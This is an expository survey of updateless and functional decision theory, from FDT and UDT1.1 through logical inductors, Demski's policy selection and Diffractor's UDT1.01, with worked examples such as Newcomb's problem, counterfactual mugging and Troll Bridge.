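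One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

Both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

She takes one box, whatever q is. Both sums include cases in which the large box is empty, although she can see that it's full. In this example the paper includes the condition "Obs = full" in the expression to maximise, but the calculation leaves it out, as the general formula requires. If the condition were applied, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so she would take both.

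### FDT beside UDT1 and UDT1.1

The table compares the rules by what the agent chooses, whether it conditions on its observation, and how it interprets "if I did this".

| Rule | Maximises over | Conditions on the observation? | Kind of "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | actions | yes | conditional probability, given the act |
| CDT | actions | yes | intervention on the physical act |
| TDT | actions | yes | intervention on the output of the decision computation |
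| UDT1 | outputs for one input | no | logical, left to the module M |
| FDT, as in the formula | actions for one observation | no | intervention on the function's output, using the graph G |
| UDT1.1 | whole input-output maps | no | logical, left to the module M |
| FDT, choosing policies | whole policies | no | intervention on the function's whole policy, using the graph G |

UDT1 and the FDT formula differ only in the last column. If the module M computes its probabilities by setting S's output in a graph, UDT1 becomes FDT. Nobody seems to have published a problem on which the two give different answers, and no one can show that they differ without knowing more about M.

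Secondary accounts disagree about whether FDT includes the correction that turned UDT1 into UDT1.1. The formula leaves it out, since it maximises over actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy and then applies it to its observation. They use the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents and doesn't affect any of the paper's examples.

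Dai's numbered copies are such a problem. The printed formula fails there for the same reasons as UDT1, whether or not G connects the variables for FDT's outputs on the two inputs. An agent that sets the whole policy avoids this difficulty.

The two versions also differ on the choice between $10 and $20, although only one agent is choosing. A pessimistic agent asks for $10 under the printed formula, as it does under UDT1. The footnotes are right about this case only if the experimenter's simulation counts as a second agent.

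MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, build policy choice into the definition. In their graphs, each ordinary variable has a second node that determines how it responds to its causes. For the agent's decision, this second node D̃ is the decision rule, and the FDT agent selects the rule d̃ that maximises

E[ U | do(D̃ = d̃) ]

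The notation separates not updating from recognising logical dependence. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the prediction depends physically on the agent's decision rule. An agent that intervenes on its rule without conditioning on the full box therefore takes one box, even if it recognises only physical causes. This agent does better than the updateless CDT agent described earlier, which refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it intervenes on its act rather than its rule.

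Physical and logical interventions lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma between twins with identical source code. MacDermott and colleagues imagine the code compiling into a policy separately for each twin. A physical intervention changes only one twin's policy, and that twin defects. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it runs, so both policies change together and the twins cooperate.

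### Surgery on a graph or conditioning

Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai among several people who had explored similar ideas. In an email later posted to LessWrong with his permission, Soares said that FDT wasn't called UDT partly because Dai didn't endorse its focus on logical counterfactuals modelled on causal graphs. Soares recalled that Dai hoped for an approach based on ordinary conditioning under logical uncertainty, in which the agent would condition on a statement such as "this source code returns this policy". Soares believed this disagreement was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

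Soares tried to keep the paper's formalism general enough to allow for Dai's approach. A footnote describes an "evidential version of FDT", which conditions on the function's output instead of intervening on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use this version because they have no definition of a probability conditional on a false logical sentence.

The usual counterexamples to EDT don't settle the disagreement. In one that Soares and Fallenstein describe, an investing agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent will pay if asked. The researcher sends a message demanding $100 million in just two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. After receiving the message, an EDT agent reasons that paying means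 there is no scandal, so it pays.

An agent that conditions on what its code returns, and not on having received the message, makes a different comparison. If its policy is to pay, it loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal:

Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million lost on average

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million lost on average

It refuses, and so does an FDT agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a function's output likewise gives no evidence about who has the lesion, so an agent that conditions on that output also smokes.

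Surgery and conditioning give different answers only if the agent sees its own output as evidence about something that doesn't depend on that output. Suppose the agent assigns a mathematical claim C a probability of 0.5. It expects to return b with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if C is false. It gets 10 if C is true, and 1 more if it returns a.

| | Return a | Return b |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
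| Setting the output, with no arrow to C | 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

A UDT1 agent whose module conditions on its output will return b to get good news about C, whereas an FDT agent returns a. A defender of conditioning can reply that the UDT1 agent's beliefs about itself are wrong. If nothing in its decision procedure depends on C, an accurate agent would see its output as independent of C, and conditioning would favour a as well. This reply depends on the method that assigns the logical probabilities to capture that independence.

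*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows the evidential route. It describes agents that predict a world that includes themselves. Such an agent is uncertain about its own policy and believes that other agents may work similarly, so conditioning on its own action changes what it expects them to do. The paper calls its decision rule a form of EDT and claims to capture some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. But an agent that conditions on everything it has observed can cooperate with a twin and still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

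### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published the objections he had raised when refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. His main formal objection is that an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't, and the theory never defines how to do this.

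He gives three reasons to doubt that a definition will be easy to find. One is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, the problem that led to the chicken rule. So if FDT recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An FDT agent avoids this by following only the arrows in G, but the arrows then need to be justified.

Another worry is that supposing the falsehood makes the agent's beliefs violate the rules of probability. The agent is still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but it is now also certain of a statement that contradicts them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on rational preference, but the theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs obey those rules. A UDT theorist may find this less worrying, because an agent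 that hasn't worked out its own output never had fully coherent probabilities, but the claim about Joyce's theorem still needs an argument.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT returns A in one problem can hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed. If it can't, it may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. The same question arises in UDT1 about the module's outputs for other inputs. If the agent chooses a whole policy, the policy specifies the output for every input it covers, but the agent has to suppose more falsehoods at once.

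Schwarz instead suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose A, and they need not follow FDT. The supposition works well when a predictor has examined the agent. If you had been the kind of person who takes one box, a good predictor would have noticed and filled the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor predicts the function that the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the prediction changing as if that function had behaved differently, which is another logical counterfactual. Their objection is most convincing when the other party knows the agent's algorithm without having examined the agent, as a twin does, because supposing that you are the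 kind of agent who cooperates doesn't by itself imply that your twin is too.

Schwarz's example "Procreation" shows what the alternative would change. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice stays the same. A UDT1 agent reasons the same way as the FDT agent, because it also does not update on its own existence.

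Schwarz's other main example is blackmail. He thinks it would be insane not to pay $1 to prevent your own ruin, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Whether an FDT agent pays depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, payment costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay and mistakenly threatens a fraction e of those who wouldn't, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so the agent refuses only when e is below 0.001. If payment costs $1 and exposure still costs $1,000,000, the agent refuses only when e is below one in a million.

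One commenter replied that Schwarz's cases are impossible if predictions are perfect, because a perfect blackmailer never threatens someone who will refuse. Schwarz answered that he had always meant fallible predictors. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, though he saw no meaningful sense in which they do better in Procreation. A later comment relayed another reader's suggestion that the person facing the blackmailer might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would do that person no harm. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

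Schwarz judges a decision theory by how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that test, CDT usually does better than FDT, since someone already facing a blackmailer gains by paying, and someone already looking at a full box gains by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares also count how an agent's disposition affects which problems it faces. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his test is better.

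## 2016 to 2019: probabilities in place of proofs

Dai's preferred approach, in which the agent conditions on what its own code returns, requires probabilities for mathematical facts. Proof-based agents don't need these probabilities, but they can act only on consequences they can prove. Several researchers therefore tried to build a source of logical probabilities that could stand in for UDT1's mathematical intuition module.

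### A prior over impossible worlds

Fallenstein's model of August 2012 was an early attempt to use probabilities in place of proofs. It takes all sentences of Peano arithmetic shorter than 3^^^3 symbols and defines a "logical world" as any way of labelling each one true or false. It discards every world whose labels are refuted by one of the first 4^^^^4 (a far larger number) theorems of Peano arithmetic, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. The probability of a sentence is then the share of remaining worlds in which it is true.

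Suppose the only sentences were p, q and "p and q". There are eight ways to label them true or false, and four contradict the meaning of "and". Discarding these leaves p and q with a probability of 1/2 each and "p and q" with 1/4. If p is also among the theorems, two more labelings are discarded, and the probability of "p and q" rises to 1/2.

Only one of the remaining worlds has every label right. The others remain because Peano arithmetic refutes them too late in the list or can't refute them at all. These worlds let the agent consider outputs that it doesn't return.

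The designer gives the agent the outputs it may return on each input, and a list of physical worlds. Each physical world has a probability pᵢ and a program Uᵢ that computes the agent's utility there. The agent compares whole input-output maps, as in UDT1.1:

1. If some map f has probability zero of being the one the agent implements, follow f.
2. Otherwise, calculate the expected utility of each map: EU(f) = Σ pᵢ × u × P(Uᵢ returns u | the agent implements f), where the sum runs over all the physical worlds i and possible utilities u.
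3. Find the best map, breaking ties alphabetically, and return its output for the input received.

The first step is a chicken rule for probabilities, under which the agent follows f if "the agent implements f" has probability zero. If the agent did follow f because of this rule, the statement would be true in the one correct logical world. The model never discards that world, so the statement's probability could not have been zero. The rule therefore never applies, and the agent never has to divide by zero.

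Any consequence with a short proof holds in every remaining world. The agent therefore handles Dai's numbered copies just as a UDT1.1 agent does.

The prior is the weak part. Fallenstein made the worlds equally likely for lack of a better idea, and Slepnev asked whether the probabilities would converge as the limits grew. For a fixed set of sentences, they do converge as the list of theorems gets longer. But Peano arithmetic can simulate the agent, so eventually every map except the one the agent actually implements has probability zero. The agent can therefore estimate its alternatives only because the list stops at an arbitrary point. Fallenstein didn't know whether these limiting probabilities would also converge as the set grew to include longer sentences, and suspected that a strange enough encoding of sentences could distort the results.

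Another reader objected that the model avoids the hard part, which is reconciling probabilities based on short proofs with the certainties established by long ones. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to understand what maximising expected utility over logical possibilities could mean. The model gives that phrase an exact meaning, but no computer could run it.

### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method whose probabilities improve as it runs. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day a slow theorem-prover proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time and that responds smoothly to prices. A trader exploits the market if, across the worlds that the theorems have not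 yet ruled out, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Its prices reflect patterns long before the individual cases can be proved. For example, if no efficient method can predict the late digits of pi, the prices come to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

The simplest way to make a decision theory out of this is to put the inductor in place of Dai's module. Let Aₙ be an agent that faces the nth problem in a sequence, let Uₙ be its utility there, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the inductor's prices on day n. The rule is:

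Aₙ = the action a that maximises Eₙ[ Uₙ | Aₙ = a ]

To get UDT1 with an input X, the agent would condition on "my program returns Y on X" and keep the fact that it received X out of the inductor's data. *Universal Inductors*, a post from soon after the paper, set the more ambitious goal of a version of Dai's theory that is updateless about logic as well as observations.

### Conditioning on an action the agent never takes

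The rule divides by the probability of the action. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and by day n the inductor is nearly sure that it will take the $5. It gives "the agent takes $10" a probability of 0.0001. The estimated payoff of taking the $10 depends on how that ten-thousandth divides between two sentences:

| Price of "takes $10 and gets 10" | Price of "takes $10 and gets 0" | Estimated payoff of taking $10 |
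|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.00004 | 0.00006 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

A price change of a hundredth of a cent is enough to reverse the decision. If the condition has a probability of exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set every probability conditional on it to 1, partly for convenience. The agent would then be certain both of getting 10 and of getting nothing.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explained why traders may not correct a wrong price. In its example of a logical inductor, one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, arranged to cancel out if the condition is false. This trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5, and 0 if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can make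 the same bets in the next problem. No other trader has enough money to move the price, so the agent keeps taking the $5 forever, although its beliefs meet the definition of a logical inductor.

This is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that proofs can fix the problem in this example. "If the agent takes $10, it gets 10" is easy to prove. An inductor will value the $10 correctly if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and respects simple logical relations between sentences. The problem remains when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, and those cases are the reason for using an inductor.

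Another commenter suggested making the market always assign each action at least some minimum probability. Eisenstat answered that this isn't enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

Garrabrant called this first obstacle "untaken actions are not observable". The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action to which the inductor gives a probability below some small ε. The agent then sees what the $10 yields and learns to take it nearly always. But an occasional bad action may be disastrous, and taking an action in order to explore may have different effects from choosing it.

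Garrabrant's example of such a difference is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent receives the 5 or 10 that it takes, plus 100 times the probability that its own inductor assigns to the agent taking the 5. An agent that predictably takes the 5 gets 5 + 100 = 105, while one that predictably takes the 10 gets only 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so that probability is the same whichever action an exploring agent takes. The agent therefore learns from experience that taking the 10 is always worth 5 more, so it settles on the 10 and loses the bonus. Similarly, an exploring agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, because its random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions.

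The other obstacle is that an inductor offers "no updatelessness for computations". Here the agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1, and a very powerful predictor doesn't know it and considers both values equally likely. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If b is 1, it also gets 100 times the probability, according to the predictor, that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. If the predictor is accurate, the four policies are worth:

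| Action if b = 0 | Action if b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that knows b takes the 10 in both cases. If b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, and if b is 1, it no longer controls what it would have done if b were 0. It averages 10 when it could have averaged 57.5, and before learning b it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant compared this with keeping a secret. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer, despite some social penalty, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret.

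A Bayesian agent could handle the case as UDT1.1 does, by returning to its prior and choosing a policy. A logical inductor has no single prior that contains all the later possibilities, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its earlier ones on new theorems.

Garrabrant had hoped that "universal inductors" would supply one. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes these as logical inductors that are never given theorems but have a proper probability distribution at every stage. The agent could condition on the axioms of arithmetic later, when it needed them. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains the flaw with a counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. A short program generates the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it is much more complicated. A powerful universal inductor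 favours simple sequences, so even before it conditions on the axioms, it assigns a high probability to the correct digit and can't give serious weight to the world in which the digit was different.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asked whether a solution to the first obstacle would also solve the second. An agent with a trustworthy account of what it would have gained by following another strategy could use that account in place of updatelessness. This reduces two problems to one, but it leaves the problem of logical counterfactuals, which every version of UDT has needed.

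### Demski's policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a more direct route. An inductor that has run for only a short time is ignorant of most mathematical facts, and the agent can use that ignorance as a substitute prior. For problem n, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor to an early stage m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. For instance, f(n) might be log n.
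2. Consider a list Πₙ of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as its input and returns an action.
3. Using the early prices, find the policy with the highest expected utility. On rare, hard-to-predict rounds, pick a policy at random instead.
4. Run the inductor on to stage n, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

With base-10 logarithms and n equal to a million, the agent chooses its policy at stage 6 and its action at stage 1,000,000. The third step maximises

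Eₘ[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = π ]

over the policies π in Πₙ. The formula has an unknown x in place of n because sentences about n itself may be too long for the market to have priced at stage m. The agent therefore evaluates each policy for a typical problem that it would face at that stage, and leaves the policy to deal with the details of the real one. The list of policies must also grow slowly, or the early prices will be badly wrong about most of its entries.

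This proposal is close to UDT1.1 with the inductor's later beliefs as the observation. It is also close to UDT2, since the options are programs, but a fixed function determines when the agent chooses. Demski considered the fixed function an advantage because it makes the proposal precise where UDT2 is not.

The method does well on several standard problems:

- **$5 and $10.** Random policies sometimes take the $10, so the agent learns what it is worth.
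- **Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.** If the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), both results still look possible. A policy of paying then has the higher expected value, and the agent pays even after it has worked out the digit.
- **Agent simulates predictor.** The predictor runs its own inductor to a stage between f(n) and n. The full agent can work out the prediction, but it chose its policy before it could do so, and the predictor can recompute that choice. The agent therefore selects a policy of taking one box.
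- **The honest researcher's demand for $100 million.** No policy changes the chance of a scandal, so the agent selects one that refuses to pay.

If the predictor in the third problem fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the agent can do slightly better still by occasionally taking both boxes. Taking one box 95.1% of the time and both boxes otherwise earns an average of $1,000,049.

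Another of Demski's examples resembles Schwarz's Procreation. A designer builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. The method selects planting if the early inductor's data don't yet reveal that the agent exists. If those data include the agent's code or sensory input, they reveal too much by the time of the choice.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski could only guess that each agent might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than its inductor assigns to the other agent cooperating. Two such agents would drift towards cooperation, but this isn't an equilibrium, because either could gain by being slightly less generous.

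### Troll Bridge and the choice of f

Demski believed that his method fails a problem called Troll Bridge, although he hadn't checked the proof in detail. Staying on this side of the bridge is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. An agent that crosses deliberately is safe. The argument that it will nevertheless refuse uses Löb's theorem, and it applies once n is large enough:

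1. Suppose the early inductor has a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. The policy that looks best then says not to cross.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields 0.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent eventually finds the proof and stops crossing, even if it began with the correct belief. A slower f only postpones this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money favored crossing. Demski answered that such a trader would lose its money as soon as the system proved that crossing was bad, at least if the inductor gives probability 1 to anything proved. He agreed that the point needed more checking.

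The choice of f is a more general weakness. If f grows quickly, the early inductor may already have worked out the digit of pi or the prediction. If f grows slowly, the agent handles more problems of this kind but chooses its policies with worse beliefs. The theory of logical induction guarantees almost nothing about these early beliefs, because its results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one can set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, so an agent that had to choose its policy that day would have no useful probabilities.

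In a later comment, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that adding levels gives more protection against learning too much but leaves the first decision to a stage that knows even less. This seems right, and no general rule for f can avoid the tradeoff, because which facts an agent should ignore depends on which problems it will face.

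The agent also can't revise its policy after choosing it. A good policy may look for better ones and imitate them, but nothing ensures that the early inductor will choose such a policy. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick", but said it solved more problems at once than any other he knew.

He concluded more broadly that an agent has only ordinary conditioning to work with, but can recover most of what people want from logical counterfactuals by returning to an earlier stage of its own reasoning. Each stage gives a different picture of what depends on the agent's choice, and in his view no stage is the correct one. This favours Dai's side in his disagreement with the FDT theorists, but it means that "what if I did this?" has no single right answer.

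### Demski's objections of 2019

By June 2019 Demski thought the problem was more fundamental than the choice of f. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. An agent that can decide when to stop thinking, as in UDT2, needs early beliefs that are at least good enough for it to recognise how poor they are. Ideally, those beliefs would already allow for everything that later reasoning might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to it, but nobody had found beliefs like that.

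His other objection concerns games, where a UDT agent has the advantage over an agent that updates. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A UDT driver can commit to going straight, and an opponent who knows this will swerve. Two UDT drivers would race to commit, but choosing a policy that allows for the other's responses takes more thought than choosing an action.

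Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium rely on the players repeating the game, in reality or in imagination. Through repetition they learn what to expect of each other, which requires updating of some kind. Repetition also creates many more equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Demski concluded that agents would need to learn to reach a good one, and that UDT discards what they would learn from.

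Demski found the same pattern in provability logic. One can read its numbered levels as rounds of a game, where □X means that X has held so far. FairBot then cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent always has, a strategy game theorists call "grim trigger". On this reading, even the agents that cooperate through proofs are using a simple learning rule. He offered the analogy as an intuition, not as a proof that coordination requires learning.

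One commenter denied that opponents could exploit an agent for thinking longer. If a clever driver in a game of chicken turns himself into a madman to make UDT swerve, UDT can choose to crash into him, and a driver who foresees this won't become a madman. Another commenter asked how a human should play chicken against a proof-searching UDT agent powerful enough to simulate him. The human would go straight, since the agent would prove that he does and then swerve. To avoid swerving, the agent would have to stop treating its own proof as a fixed fact, and no version of UDT specifies how to do that. The first commenter conceded that this agent would swerve.

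Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but being updateless about logic no longer seemed to make sense to him. He was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. He suggested that an agent might learn from experience when to act as UDT recommends, instead of starting from a fixed prior. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also relies on experience. It proposes a standard of rational choice for agents that don't know all logical truths and that face decision problems repeatedly, including games against one another.

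## 2023 to 2026: UDT as a search over policies in a finite tree

Like Demski, Dai had doubts, and he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he wasn't sure whether UDT was "even on the right track". He thought FDT might have interested more philosophers if its proponents had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He listed seven puzzles, including the old question of how to define logical counterfactuals.

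One problem concerns indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". Suppose a machine will copy you tomorrow, and copy 1 will be able to give up $1 so that copy 2 gets $10. Today you want copy 1 to do it, because you may turn out to be either copy. Tomorrow, a selfish copy 1 will refuse. A UDT agent avoids this conflict because its utility function ranks whole execution histories and can't single out one copy as "me". But people seem to have indexical values, and UDT provides no guidance on how to act on them.

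Dai also questioned how UDT treats anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about which observer one is. Suppose a coin toss produces one copy of you on heads and two on tails, and every copy can bet on tails. A UDT agent that cares about the copies' total winnings bets as if the probability of tails were 2/3, and one that cares about their average winnings bets as if it were 1/2. UDT therefore turns a dispute about probability into a difference in preferences. Dai asked whether this is right and where such preferences would come from.

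In another puzzle, a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma and can't tell who is who. Suppose 10% are CDT agents and the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and if they all defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average.

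The rest of the list covers the race to commit before others do, the general difficulty of game theory between UDT agents, and the fact that people can't read their own source code and so can't calculate their correlations with others.

### The tree and the number of policies

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, looks for a version of UDT that an agent with limited computing power could run. It starts from the difficulty of computing the best policy, which none of the puzzles above addresses.

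The setting has a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps, n. A history is the string of observations so far. At every history shorter than n, including the empty one, the agent acts and the environment produces another observation. Three functions complete the description:

- A policy π gives an action for every history shorter than n.
- An environment e takes the whole policy π and the current history, and returns a probability for each possible next observation.
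- A utility function U gives each complete history a number between 0 and 1.

Because e takes the whole policy as input, an observation can depend on what the agent would do at histories it never reaches. Counterfactual mugging needs two steps, with the coin toss as the first observation and the agent's balance as the second. After heads, the balance that e returns includes the prize if π(tails) is "pay".

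UDT1.1 then selects the policy

π\* = argmax_π E[ U | π, e ]

where the expected value is the average utility of the histories that π and e produce together. The formula has no mathematical intuition module. The environment already lists what would follow from every policy, so whoever supplies e has settled the logical counterfactuals in advance.

With two observations, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 decision points. With two actions, there are therefore 2^(2^n − 1) policies. Describing an arbitrary environment requires a probability for each combination of policy and decision point.

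| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Numbers that describe an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 896 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion | about 67 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 | about 9 × 10^310 |

No shortcut works for every environment. For any policy, there is an environment that shows a good first observation if the agent has exactly that policy and a bad one otherwise, and utility depends only on that observation. If a method treats the environment as a black box and tests policies one at a time, each failure rules out only one policy, so with five steps it needs about a billion tests on average. An agent that reads the environment's code, as Slepnev's agents do, might find the winning policy there, unless the code specifies it through a calculation too long to run.

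Diffractor also argues that an updateless agent only appears to need no data about its environment, because the data is already in its prior, with no explanation of where it came from. This is true of a typical environment in the table but not of all of them. Counterfactual mugging, for example, can be written in a few lines of code, however many idle steps one adds to the tree.

But a prior that is neutral between all environments can't guide the choice of policy. With three steps, there are 128 environments that each reward exactly one policy, a different one in each case. If the prior makes them equally likely, every policy has an expected utility of 1/128, so a UDT1.1 agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another. It can choose well only if its prior favours some of these environments.

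Learning theory, which studies when an algorithm can learn to do well in every environment of a given set, has a similar result. An algorithm needs examples of nearly all 2^n cases to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no property of n-bit strings. Diffractor blames UDT's slow progress on attempts to handle all policy-dependent environments at once, and predicts that any prior that works well will favour a much smaller and more structured set.

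### When choosing one action at a time is enough

Suppose that the agent can randomise, so that its policy gives a probability for each action at each history. Choosing action by action, as UDT1 does, finds the best policy if expected utility is an affine function of these probabilities. This means that it is a constant plus a separate linear term for each history h:

EU(π) = c + Σ g_h(π(h))

The agent can then maximise each term without knowing what it would do elsewhere.

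For example, suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way a fair coin lands, and also pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. Let x be the probability that you pay on heads and y the probability that you pay on tails:

EU = 0.5 × (10,000y − 100x) + 0.5 × (10,000x − 100y) = 4,950x + 4,950y

Paying is better on either result, whatever you would do on the other.

The choice between $10 and $20, in which the agent gets nothing unless its answers on heads and tails match, doesn't meet the condition. If x and y are now the probabilities of asking for $20 on heads and on tails, then:

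EU = 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y) = 10 − 10x − 10y + 30xy

The product xy makes the best x depend on y.

The series mostly uses a related condition called local affineness, which applies to the probability of each next observation rather than to expected utility. With two observations and two actions, specifying a locally affine environment takes only one constant for each decision point and one number for each pair of decision points. The total is 56 numbers for three steps, instead of 896, and about a million for ten steps. Any environment with smoothly varying probabilities has a locally affine approximation near a given policy, just as a smooth curve has a tangent at each point.

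### Influence and bad early commitments

Local affineness lets us measure how much one decision affects another part of the tree. With two actions and two observations, the influence of a decision on an event is the change in the event's probability when the agent switches its action.

This helps with the worry that a UDT agent's ignorant early beliefs will bind it to bad decisions forever. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching history h, and m(h) be how much the action at h influences the first observation. Roughly, the agent at h mostly tries to make its present situation go well when μ(h) is larger than m(h), and mostly acts for the sake of the start of the tree when m(h) is larger.

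An environment that rewards exactly one policy is a trap by this measure. If an agent has the rewarded policy, switching any of its actions spoils the first observation, so the influence is 1 everywhere. An agent that takes such an environment seriously may follow that policy whatever it later observes.

Diffractor's stricter form of local affineness rules this out. It requires every probability to stay between 0 and 1 whatever the policy, so the influences on any one event can add up to at most 1. On average, then, the agent passes through at most one history where m(h) exceeds μ(h), because the expected number is the sum of μ(h) over those histories, which is less than the sum of m(h). This limits only the average, so on a very improbable path the agent might go on deferring to its early beliefs.

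### The UDT1.01 algorithm

A policy in the tree is a table of responses to what the agent observes in its environment. But the agent also responds to its own calculations, such as its estimate of what a policy would yield. The series calls the entries in the table "plannable" observations and the results of calculations "unplanned" ones. Adding the calculations to the table doesn't help, because a larger table requires further calculations to fill in.

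UDT1.01 is a rule for using unplanned information without planning for all of it. It looks for small improvements to the policy the agent already expects to follow:

1. At history h, estimate the probabilities of other histories, the agent's own policy and the influence of its actions.
2. For each action, estimate how expected utility would change if the agent took that action at h slightly more often.
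3. Take the action with the largest increase.

It may seem rash to turn "slightly more often" into "certainly", but an example shows how this can work. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, where winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If the agent fights with probability p, the monster is prepared with the same probability, and a prepared monster wins. Both probabilities are affine in p, but expected utility isn't:

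EU = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. Its slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent fights if it thinks p is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it thinks p is above 1/4. Accurate self-predictions can settle only around 1/4, so the agent fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. This works only if the monster can't foresee individual fights. If it could, it would win them all, and the agent would average 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

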